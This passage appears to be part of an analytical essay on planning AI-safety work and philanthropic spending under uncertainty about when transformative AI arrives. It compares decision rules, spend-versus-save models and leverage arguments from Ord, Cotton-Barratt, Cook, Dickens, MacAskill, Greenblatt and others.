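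### Are flexible plans mediocre everywhere?

One objection to anytime plans, that a plan made to suit every date won't be very good for any of them, is partly right. Under each forecast in the example, a specialised plan beats the anytime plan, so a funder with good reason to trust one forecaster should take the specialised plan that does best under that forecast.

Lempert and colleagues judge robustness by comparing a plan with its alternatives, so a plan can be safe in every scenario without being robust. A plan that scored 1 point whatever happened would be perfectly predictable, but it would fail their test because its regrets would be 9, 8 and 19.

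The objection is stronger when only a large success counts. Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness may be the wrong test for an entrepreneur who will risk a lot for great wealth, because the entrepreneur cares most about the few futures where huge gains are possible. Some AI safety work may have a similar threshold. If safeguards that are 60% as strong as needed wouldn't stop a takeover at all, then 6 points might be worth no more than 0. Suppose the funder needs at least 10 points for success. The even split implies a 40% chance of early arrival, 30% of middle and 30% of late. The sprint then has a 40% chance of success, while the long investment and the anytime plan each have a 30% chance. That funder should choose the sprint, although it has the lowest expected value of the three.

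A community could also let everyone specialise and rely on the mix to cover the different dates. With the example's payoffs, an even split between the sprint and the long investment gives 5, 7 and 11.5, which is worse than the anytime plan in every column. For the mix to match the anytime plan's expected value, the specialised plans' payoffs would have to be about 20% higher than assumed. That seems quite possible when people's talents and opportunities differ a lot, but much less likely when a single team has to learn both jobs.

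### Ord's objection to minimising regret

Ord thinks fear of regret leads people to reject good slow projects. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, he imagines finishing a new book and transformative AI arriving while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel awful about the wasted years, but he thinks this feeling is a poor guide, and that no textbook on rationality tells people to ask "Is there some chance I feel like a chump?" before deciding.

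Ord thinks expected impact should guide them. A five-year project can easily make up for the fifth of its value it loses to early arrival if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one, and he says such gaps aren't that uncommon. His example is Giving What We Can, an organisation he founded for people who pledge to donate part of their income. It had dozens of people working together within five years, and about 10,000 had joined after roughly 17 years.

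He objects to dread of wasted effort, which is different from Savage's rule. In the three-plan example, a funder who dreads wasted effort would avoid the long investment, because it achieves nothing if AI arrives early, and would choose the sprint. But the sprint has the largest maximum regret of the three. Savage's rule gives missed opportunities the same weight as wasted work, whereas people tend to notice wasted work, such as an abandoned manuscript, more than a missed opportunity, such as an organisation nobody founded.

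With Ord's own numbers, maximizing expected value and minimizing the largest regret both favor the slow project. If the slow project has an 80% chance of yielding 10 and otherwise yields nothing, while the quick project always yields 1, the slow project has an expected value of 8, compared with 1 for the quick project. Its largest regret is 1, compared with 9 for the quick project.

They can still disagree when the differences between plans are small. If flexibility reduces the anytime plan's payoffs by 10%, its expected value for the evenly split funder falls to 8.1, below the long investment's 8.4. Its largest regret across forecasts is still the smallest, at 3.0 against 3.7. A funder who believes in the even split should follow Ord and choose the long investment. If the even split is only a compromise between people who can't agree, giving up 0.3 points of expected value to reduce the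 largest regret looks reasonable.

Ord's advice best suits individuals and funders with many separate projects, because they can accept that some will fail. A foundation with two hundred grants can tolerate AI overtaking forty of them. The advice suits governments less well, because each has only one country to protect and has to answer to people with different forecasts.

His advice to governments is close to robust decision making. He told 80,000 Hours that the town in his volcano comparison needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

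## Should effort be spent now or built up for later?

A planner can also turn today's effort into more effort later. A funder can leave money in the stock market, and a researcher can spend a year recruiting colleagues instead of doing research. Either choice may achieve a lot if transformative AI arrives late, but nothing if it arrives next year.

### Which work gains from waiting

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) examines which kinds of work are worth more early and which are worth more late. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) Ord's main reason to wait is nearsightedness: the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find out afterwards that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream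 researchers would have done the same work anyway.

Four other effects favour an early start:

- **Course setting** means finding out that a community is heading the wrong way and turning it round. If it is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, every year of delay adds more people with the wrong training.
- **Self-improvement** is a lasting gain in ability. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end because there are more years in which to use it. An organisation that makes itself less likely to collapse benefits in the same way.
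- **Growth** uses labour to obtain more labour. Ord thinks that an hour spent early on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. He expects such growth to level off once the movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and he warns that growing too fast can change a movement's values or break it up.
- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that have to follow one another. A builder can't start the tenth floor before the ninth, however many workers are available. Ord was least sure of this effect, since the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

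Ord concluded that people should begin with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most direct research until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He allowed for some early research, for instance to find out whether a risk is credible or to win academic respect for the field, but he valued it mainly for its effect on later work.

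This advice relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, about 25 years away at the time. Ord recommended the preparatory work for "the next decade", which has now passed. Even a planner who accepts his whole argument and still expects human-level AI around 2040 should by now be shifting towards direct research.

### Uncertain dates and a growing field

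Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that Ord's picture needs a correction when nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it arrives late, many people will have had decades to work on its safety, so one more year of work today will add little. If it arrives soon, only the people already working can help, so each year of their work matters more. The argument also assumes that extra work has diminishing returns and that more people will work on the problem later.

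His model compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He assumes that we have very little idea how hard the safety problem is, so the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. Going from 10 researchers to 100 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, and the value of one extra unit of work is proportional to 1 divided by the total. The value of early-focused work relative to late-focused work is

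(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

where p is the probability of each case, n is how well today's work fits the problem in that case, and r is the total work the problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then part of Oxford University. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, yet extra work aimed at it came out about three times as valuable.

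The formula makes it easy to see what each assumption contributes. Cotton-Barratt calculated the 3.3 and the 0.66 in this table, and the other values follow from his formula and medians.

| Assumption changed | Value of early-focused work relative to late-focused work |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 |
| Returns don't diminish | 0.33 |
| Both problems receive the same total work | 0.33 |
| Returns diminish more slowly (success rises with the square root of work) | 1.04 |
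| Work today attracts more work later | 0.66 |

Without diminishing returns or a growing field, late-focused work is about three times as valuable as early-focused work. If the arrival date were known, there would be no need to divide effort between early and late cases, and Ord's ordering would apply with little change.

The 0.66 comes from a second model, in which work on both problems grows exponentially and anyone who adds 1% to the total today keeps it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that boost is worth the same whenever AI arrives. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received, since adding 1% to a small total takes less work. Cotton-Barratt considers this model unrealistic because growth never levels off, and he expects the truth to lie between the two models.

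The numbers deserve little trust. They come from between five and eight people at one institute, and the guesses for the last factor in the formula ranged from 1.4 to 30. Using the lowest estimate for every factor gives a ratio of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. The point that a planner can't simply divide effort in proportion to probability is more reliable, although people still dispute how much extra weight early arrival deserves.

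The probabilities have also changed. Ord's current distribution, which has a median of 2038, would make the two periods in the 2015 model about equally likely. If the other medians were unchanged, the ratios would become 15 in the first model and 3 in the second, so both would favour early-focused work. But the other medians have probably changed too, since far more people work on AI safety now than in 2015.

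### When waiting pays

Suppose returns are linear, so that twice the money does twice the good, and that money unspent when AI arrives is useless. Assume also that unspent money grows at a rate g per year, and that the hazard rate h, the chance that AI arrives in the next year given that it hasn't arrived yet, is constant.

A dollar saved for t years at growth rate g becomes e^(gt) dollars. If AI arrives at a constant hazard rate h, the chance that it has not arrived by then is e^(−ht). The expected amount of useful spending is the product, e^((g−h)t), so waiting increases it only if g is greater than h.

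If transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, a constant hazard rate h satisfies e^(−10h) = 0.5, so h is about 7% a year. At a 5% return, compounded continuously, a dollar saved for ten years grows to $1.65 but has only an even chance of being useful, so it is worth 82 cents of spending today. At a 10% return, it grows to $2.72 and is worth $1.36.

At a return of 5%, saving is better than spending now only if the median arrival date is more than about 14 years away, and Ord's median is sooner than that. The AI Futures forecasters put the chance that AI better than top experts will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%. A funder who agreed with them in November 2026 would have needed savings to grow by between 54% and 186% by the end of 2027 to break even.

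Here, g has to measure what the money can achieve. If researchers' pay rises 3% a year faster than other prices, a 5% real return buys only about 2% more research each year. Nearsightedness raises g. If an hour of research becomes ten times as useful over 25 years because the threat gets clearer, that adds about 9% a year. In 2014, with a median of 2040, the hazard rate was under 3%, so Ord had good reason to postpone direct research even if the money earned nothing. With a median ten years away, 9% is only slightly above the hazard rate.

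Hazard rates are unlikely to stay constant. With lopsided distributions like Ord's, the hazard typically rises for some years, then falls if transformative AI still hasn't arrived. A funder could therefore be right to spend quickly now and to save more in 2040. The linear rule is also too extreme, because under it a funder should spend either everything or nothing, and would never spend if g stayed above h forever.

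### Dividing a budget between now and later

Diminishing returns usually favor spending some of a budget now and saving the rest. In an invented example, a funder with a budget of 1 spends a share x now and invests the rest, which grows by G (G = 1 means it doubles). With probability q, AI arrives early and the savings are lost. Otherwise, the funder spends them before AI arrives. The good done is the natural logarithm, ln, of total spending.

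- If AI arrives early, total spending is x.
- If AI arrives late, total spending is x + (1 + G)(1 − x), which simplifies to 1 + G − Gx.
- The expected good is q ln(x) + (1 − q) ln(1 + G − Gx).
- At the best x, a little more spending now gains as much in the early case as it loses in the late one, so q/x = (1 − q)G/(1 + G − Gx).
- Solving for x gives x = q(1 + G)/G. If that is more than 1, the funder should spend everything now.

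| Chance that AI arrives early | Savings grow by half | Savings double | Savings triple | Savings grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

If early work keeps some of its value, the best share to spend now is larger than the chance of early arrival, because money spent early also counts if AI arrives late. When a share c of the early work carries over, the formula becomes q(1 + G)/(1 + G − c). With a 30% chance of early arrival and savings that double, the funder should spend 30% of the budget now if nothing carries over, 40% if half does and 60% if everything does. Course setting can push c above 1, because a dollar spent on finding the right direction may save several dollars later. Once c reaches 1.4 in this example, the funder should spend the whole budget now.

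Other people's work changes the answer just as much. If other donors will add an amount equal to today's whole budget in the late case, the best share to spend now rises from 0.6 to 0.9, because savings would add less alongside their money. But if past work already equals what the whole budget could buy today, the best share falls to 0.2, because useful work would already exist even if transformative AI arrived early. A funder therefore needs to know how much useful work exists and who else will soon fund more before choosing a spending rate.

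### What larger models recommend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models spending year by year. In the model, one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it among research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. Influence fades with a half-life of under three years and gets more expensive as competitors appear. Accumulated research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success, given the user's probability distribution for when AGI will arrive.

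With the values Cook and Corlouer chose, the best average spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year, was roughly:

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that this was too low. The table's figures are rough, since their text also gives 6.5% and 9% for the hard case with a 2050 median. The choice of schedule hardly matters in that case, because the best schedule beat constant spending of 4% a year by less than 2%. With medium difficulty and a 2030 median, the best schedule did 39% better.

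The S-shaped curve can lead to strategies that logarithmic returns can't. A funder with too little money to reach the steep part of the curve may do best to save until it can. In a few cases, the best strategy in the model is to save for late arrival even though AI will probably come early, but only if success is almost impossible at first and becomes much more likely after a few decades of preparation.

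Cook later randomly varied nearly all the inputs to find a spending rate that does well across many scenarios. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and called the results preliminary, but they suggest that the 35% figure suits only a funder who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and is confident that making it go well is hard.

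The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". One was out of date within weeks. He estimated that the wealth available to effective altruism, the movement behind much of this funding, had grown by about 21% a year since 2015, to $32.3 billion. That total included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Without his fortune, growth was about 6% a year. Cook and Corlouer report that slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though it stays above what funders were spending. This is the opposite of the hazard-rate rule, because each year's spending in their model has steeply diminishing returns, so a funder who expects its wealth to grow quickly loses little by spending more now.

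They also tested a "fire alarm", a final period in which everyone knows AGI is about to arrive. Being able to spend 10% of the money in the final six months raised the value of the outcome by 36%. But the equations raise research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so the comparison depends on the unit of money. $100 million buys about three times as much research before the alarm as after it if money is measured in millions of dollars, but a hundred times as much if it is measured in dollars. The gains from a fire alarm therefore mean little, although the table above is unaffected because it assumes no alarm.

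Cook and Corlouer consider their model's treatment of other funders its biggest weakness. The model has no separate term for safety research that other people pay for, which matters most if AI arrives late. It also assumes a single funder, whereas a real foundation has to guess how others will respond if it spends faster.

Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, found much lower spending rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In his model, donors choose once a decade how much to spend, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. If they haven't funded enough research by then, everyone dies; otherwise, they can spend what is left on other good things. With a median arrival date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. With a median arrival ten years away, it is 5% for the first decade, and with a median arrival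 a century away, the donors spend nothing for fifty years.

These rates are low largely because the donors value the money left over. In an earlier version of the model, the donors cared only about avoiding extinction, and they spent far more each decade, sometimes everything. Dickens preferred the later version because fast spending looks trivially right when donors have nothing else to spend money on. In both versions, earlier arrival calls for faster spending. Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly at any scale, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

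Dickens tried the same model with labour in place of money. If recruiting and training grows the workforce by 20% a year and the median date is 2050, the model implies that everyone should recruit and train until 2050 before doing any direct research. That result assumes the growth rate holds for about three decades, which would make the workforce more than 200 times as large. Ord's warning that movements level off seems much more plausible, and it would mean starting direct work earlier.

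Dickens's newest model, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), is simpler. It assumes that a donor who knew when transformative AI would arrive would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts can have compounding effects and late gifts benefit from better information. A donor who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in five or ten years puts half the money on each schedule, giving 15% of the original sum each year for the first five years and 5% each year for the next five. In general, the share for year T is the sum of p(t)/t over every possible arrival year t from T onwards, where p(t) is the probability of arrival in year t. With a median arrival time of seven years, the donor gives about 20% a year at first and less over time.

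This rule is easy to follow, and Dickens recommends recalculating before each donation. But the model assumes that giving is spread evenly, so it doesn't show that doing so beats saving or spending quickly. It also leaves out investment returns. Dickens thinks a 5% return would change little, while a commenter suggested that funds betting on AI could earn 50 to 100% a year. Dickens replied that a few years of high returns are no reason to expect them to continue, which is fair. But if they did continue, they would exceed all but the highest hazard rates.

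### Does saved money lose its value when AI arrives?

The hazard-rate rule assumes that money is worthless once AI arrives. The philosopher Will MacAskill disputes this in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson. He argues that large donors should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Investments might return 10 to 100 times their original value by then, and donors could buy AI labour instead of struggling to hire people. The two men describe the research as early-stage, and the case is much weaker for small donors.

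*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested giving about 5% of a large donor's budget before the end of 2029, and recommends 30 to 50% instead. In the two-period example, with savings that grow tenfold, spending 5% now is right only if there is a 4.5% chance that the savings become useless, while spending 30 to 50% fits a chance of 27 to 45%. Few people who take early AI risk seriously would put the chance of losing everything as low as 4.5%, so MacAskill's figure depends heavily on money keeping its value through the intelligence explosion. Cook has since guessed that capital most likely won't be useful after superintelligence, and that donors should give more aggressively.

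Manifund's main argument for giving early is that other donors will also have more to give later, since many of them already hold shares in AI companies. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the relevant funding. If that donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $10 billion could be 1% of a trillion dollars a year. Those figures start from $100 billion a year of new giving that has not yet begun. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discusses an estimate of $40 billion and stresses that even this depends on the volatile valuations of two companies. Donors would still have reason to give early if new giving were much smaller than Manifund expects, but a fiftyfold difference in impact is too much to count on.

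The two sides are closer on what to fund now. MacAskill thinks the best current grants are often those that will help donors give more, faster and better when the explosion comes. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do this, because new organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and donors need practice at giving large sums. MacAskill worries that his argument would fail if good philanthropy depends on learning from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. Such learning is an example of Ord's serial depth. A donor who plans to give away billions in 2030 would be wise to start now by practising with millions.

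## Does early arrival deserve more weight than its probability, and for whom?

In Cotton-Barratt's model, extra work aimed at early arrival did more good than extra work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival was less likely. This was because early arrival had more leverage, meaning that a given effort would do more good if that scenario happened. Anyone who thinks leverage varies between arrival dates should weight each date by its probability multiplied by its leverage.

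Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. If a year of work is equally useful whenever AI arrives, arrival in that period deserves 20% of a planner's weight. If the work is three times as useful when AI arrives early, the share rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. If it is only two-thirds as useful, the share falls to 14%. Two people with the same forecast can therefore disagree about what to work on.

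### The case for extra weight

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for giving early arrival extra weight in a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*. He agrees that planners should use a wide distribution but thinks most people should focus on early arrival. His argument rests partly on leverage and partly on his view that early arrival is likely. He gives AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

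Like Cotton-Barratt, Ord thinks each person's work counts for more if AI arrives while the field is still small. In his Forethought essay, he says the neglect of AI safety today can matter more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late.

Early arrival is also easier to prepare for, since the models, companies and officials involved will probably be much the same as today's. Greenblatt adds that people tend to think better about dangers that feel close and concrete.

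He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, and that most work achieves more when the danger is greater. He says this depends on his own view of the risk, and some invented numbers show how strongly. Suppose a project raises the odds of avoiding an AI takeover by a tenth:

| Chance of avoiding takeover without the project | Chance with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.4% | 0.4 |
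| 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.5 |

The project achieves about five times as much when the outcome is close to even as when success or failure is nearly certain. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance if AI arrives in 2028 and a 95% chance if it arrives in 2040 should favour work for 2028. A pessimist who puts those chances at 5% and 50% should favour work for 2040, although both think early arrival is more dangerous.

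Greenblatt's last argument is that work aimed at early arrival is likely to stay fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival would probably be less useful if AI comes early. A related argument is that plans for late arrival can wait. If AI hasn't arrived by 2030, a team that spent four years on urgent work can still make a new plan, but if AI arrives halfway through a team's ten-year plan, the team can't get those years back.

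That works only for jobs that a team can start late. Community building needs many years, and some international agreements may require several steps in order. Many people in AI safety are also early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years than now. A campaigner who thinks the current US government won't regulate AI may do better to prepare for a later one.

### What success would be worth

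Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill accept that neglect and danger are reasons to give early arrival more weight, but they argue in a January 2026 research note for Forethought that these are only part of the calculation. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one, and how good it is may depend on when AI arrives.

They distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. If P is the chance of avoiding takeover and K is the value of the future without one, then

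- takeover impact is the increase in P, multiplied by K
- trajectory impact is the increase in K, multiplied by P.

Suppose that P, the chance of avoiding a takeover, is 80%, and that K, the expected value of the future without a takeover, is 30 on a scale where the best achievable future scores 100 and a takeover scores 0. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point then adds 0.3 to the expected value of the future, while work on trajectory that raises K by one point adds 0.8. A planner therefore needs to know K to judge work against takeover, and P to judge work on trajectory.

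Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. Progress then speeds up sharply, while governments have invested little in AI safety and no binding international agreement exists. The AI safety community has plenty of money but can't spend most of it well in time.
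- By the end of 2035, the leader is probably still American but could well be Chinese. Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better, and progress after automation is probably slower.
- By the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The AI safety community has had almost twenty more years to learn and raise money, though it may struggle to find good uses for the money if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China.

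To estimate K, each author guessed the chance of avoiding each of four kinds of failure, assuming no AI takeover. For each row in the table, they also assumed that the failures in the rows above it don't happen.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
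| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Good enough values are ones that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection. The last kind of failure includes locking in a set of values too early and failing to strike bargains between groups that want different things.

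By Taylor's estimates, avoiding takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and by MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore work on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill). Avoiding takeover is also worth more in 2035 than in 2045, by 93% on Taylor's published figures and 58% on MacAskill's. However, Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, and this correction would reduce the 93% to about 75%.

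These numbers are very rough, as the authors acknowledge. They had expected the value of the future to be highest if AI arrived late, but changed their minds, partly because China seemed more likely to lead by then. They warn that 2027 could easily have ranked highest if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day.

Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two factors, which are also the vaguest. With only the first two, 2035 is ahead by 4% on Taylor's estimates and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for the other factors "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last one. (The third factor also covers milder concentrations of power, such as rule by a hundred people, so it isn't only about values.)

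Assumptions about China also have a large effect on their results. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, if AI arrives in 2027, 30% if it arrives in 2035 and 50% if it arrives in 2045. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gets such a lead, but between 7% and 22% if the United States does. If a Chinese lead were no riskier than an American one, her other inputs would put 2035 about 44% ahead of 2027, so the case for 2035 should be stronger for readers who think she is too pessimistic about China.

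### Different advice for researchers and funders

For work to prevent AI takeover, Forethought's advice to people who can start now is close to Greenblatt's. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can reduce risk by 30 to 50% more in the early scenario, which is enough to make up for the lower value of success there, so they think these people should focus on early arrival. If work aimed at early arrival reduced risk three times as much as work aimed at 2035, it would be about twice as valuable after their correction for the lower value of success.

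They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives by 2027, good projects will probably run short of skilled people before they run short of money, because new organisations and new researchers need time to become useful. By 2035, funders will have had more time to increase their spending. Slower progress might also give them a period when they can buy large amounts of human-level AI labour, if money still buys anything useful by then, which Manifund and MacAskill dispute.

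The effective altruism community's growth supports the same advice. Taylor and MacAskill say the community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years. But governments and other donors would probably spend more too, so the extra money would go into a less neglected field.

For work on trajectory, they tentatively recommend planning for even later dates, such as 2045. This work is worthwhile only if humanity avoids a takeover, and they think avoiding one is more likely if AI arrives late, since safety research will have advanced and progress will probably be slower. They aren't certain of this, because today's models learn human values from human text and a later kind of AI might not.

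They are also unsure when people can improve the future most. In twenty years, people should understand the problem better but may have less influence. Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading AI companies, and they would find it much harder to influence a government project, especially a Chinese one.

Greenblatt says he finds this objection the most persuasive. He would give more weight to late arrival if a large share of all work should aim at better futures, and if that work had more leverage when AI came late. He doubts both but is very uncertain. So he and the Forethought authors disagree less about how to prevent a takeover than about how much effort to put into it.

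### A two-year master's degree

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* applies leverage to a single career choice. It was published in Multiplier, the newsletter of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds AI safety work. Levin imagines someone choosing between taking a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 and starting an entry-level policy job immediately. He assumes the degree makes each later year of work 40% more useful until the end of 2036 and makes no difference after that.

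If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equally good. The person works either seven years without the degree or five years with it, and each year with the degree counts 1.4 times as much (5 × 1.4 = 7). When Levin replaces the single date with a distribution, getting the degree is slightly better.

Levin then replaces arrival dates with "decision importance", the share of decisions shaping AI's effect on the future that fall in each period. People have probably made some of these decisions already, and they may make others years after AI can automate research. His figures come from a conversation with Greenblatt, who put 15% of decision importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036. Even someone who shares Greenblatt's early dates can therefore expect most of the important decisions to come later.

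Levin next multiplies each period by its leverage:

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because by then the person is equally useful either way. Without leverage, starting work now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better. With leverage, starting now scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 and the degree still scores 63, so the person should skip it.

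| Leverage before 2029 | Start work now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 63 |
| 1.2 | 63 | 63 |
| 1.5 | 67.5 | 63 |
| 3 | 90 | 63 |

At a leverage of 1.5, starting work is still better, but only by about 7%. The two options would tie if the degree made the person 50% more useful instead of 40%. At a leverage of 3, the degree would have to double the person's usefulness to tie.

There is little evidence for the multiplier. Levin says the numbers may be totally wrong, since he adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of his colleagues. He thinks the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as those for lower ones.

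Some of the 15 points before 2029 may also belong to decisions made in 2026, before the degree would start. If only 12 points remain for 2027 and 2028, the leverage needed for a tie rises from 1.2 to 1.5. In the model, a policy adviser's work in 2027 affects only decisions made in 2027 and 2028. But a law the adviser helps write may shape decisions for years, which is another reason to start at once.

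The result also depends on how soon the important decisions come. Suppose the share of them that comes before 2029 changes, while the later periods keep their proportions to each other. With no extra leverage, the degree is worth taking as long as that share is below about 17%. The limit falls to 12% with a leverage of 1.5, and to below 7% with a leverage of 3. Someone who expects AI to overtake top experts in 2027 or 2028 would probably put the share well above 17%, and should then skip the degree even with no extra leverage.

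Levin says he probably won't return to his master's after a four-year leave, but he isn't telling everyone to avoid graduate school. He considers a degree fairly flexible because it becomes quite useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. He thinks research aimed at late arrival is a worse investment, because researchers have to guess what AI will look like by then and many more people will be working on the problem.

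### How much better does slow work have to be?

Ord's Forethought essay lists work that produces results only after several years: founding research fields, organisations or movements; writing books; doing foundational research; finishing a doctorate; changing careers; working one's way up in government; and training students in AI safety or governance. He says most of these look poor to anyone who counts only the next three years.

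By his own calculation, a five-year book keeps 80% of its expected value, but this leaves out leverage. Suppose the alternative is a quick project that does one unit of good if AI arrives late and L units if it arrives early. The book does m units of good if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early. With a 1 in 5 chance of early arrival, the book is better if 0.8m is more than 0.2L + 0.8.

If a share c of the quick project's value carries over to late arrival, the last term becomes 0.8c. The table gives the value m must exceed.

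| Chance that AI arrives first | Leverage of early work | Quick work carries over fully | Half of it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

With Ord's dates, a book that would do twice as much good as the quick project can still be the better choice, even if early work has three times the leverage. With the same leverage and a 50% chance that AI arrives first, the book has to do more than four times as much good. Ord thinks people's best options are often several times better than their second best, so some slow projects would meet even that requirement. Levin's degree doesn't meet it, because it adds only 40% a year.

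With Ord's dates, reducing carry-over from all to half lowers the required multiple by 0.5, as much as reducing leverage from 3 to 1. So for a planner who broadly agrees with him about the date, carry-over matters as much as leverage, which people argue about more. If early arrival has a 50% chance, the same reduction in leverage has four times the effect of the reduction in carry-over.

### What evidence is there on carry-over?

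There is very little evidence on how well work aimed at one arrival date transfers to another. Greenblatt says that work for late arrival tends to transfer less well "in practice", but he gives no examples. Taylor and MacAskill suggest that urgent work can transfer by training people who can later turn to other problems. Neither source measures how much of an earlier project remained useful.

Two past examples give Ord some support. About ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance, a term Ord didn't understand at the time. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. Ord also hesitated to start *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close. He finished it in time, and many people who now work on the largest risks tell him the book inspired them.

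Both projects would matter if transformative AI arrived next year, so slow work can be useful for an early arrival if it starts long enough beforehand. Work that began in 2016 may be ready in time, but a field founded in 2026 could still be too late. Ord also chose two successes, and a fair test would include books that nobody read and fields that never grew.

AI technology has changed so much in a decade that a lot of technical work must have lost its value, whatever arrival date it was meant for. Research done today for the systems of 2035 may rest on wrong guesses about them, and safeguards built for today's models may not fit those systems either. If work aimed at early arrival does carry over better, that is more likely because of the people and institutions it leaves behind than because of the safeguards. A company that hires contractors for six months and lets them go would then benefit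 much less later than one that builds a permanent team.

Some work aimed at early arrival could do harm if AI arrives late. For example, a company might decide that powerful AI is coming soon anyway and that a careful developer should lead, then speed up the whole field by trying to take the lead. Greenblatt thinks the damage from work aimed at early arrival is usually small, but says people doing it should still consider what happens if AI takes longer.

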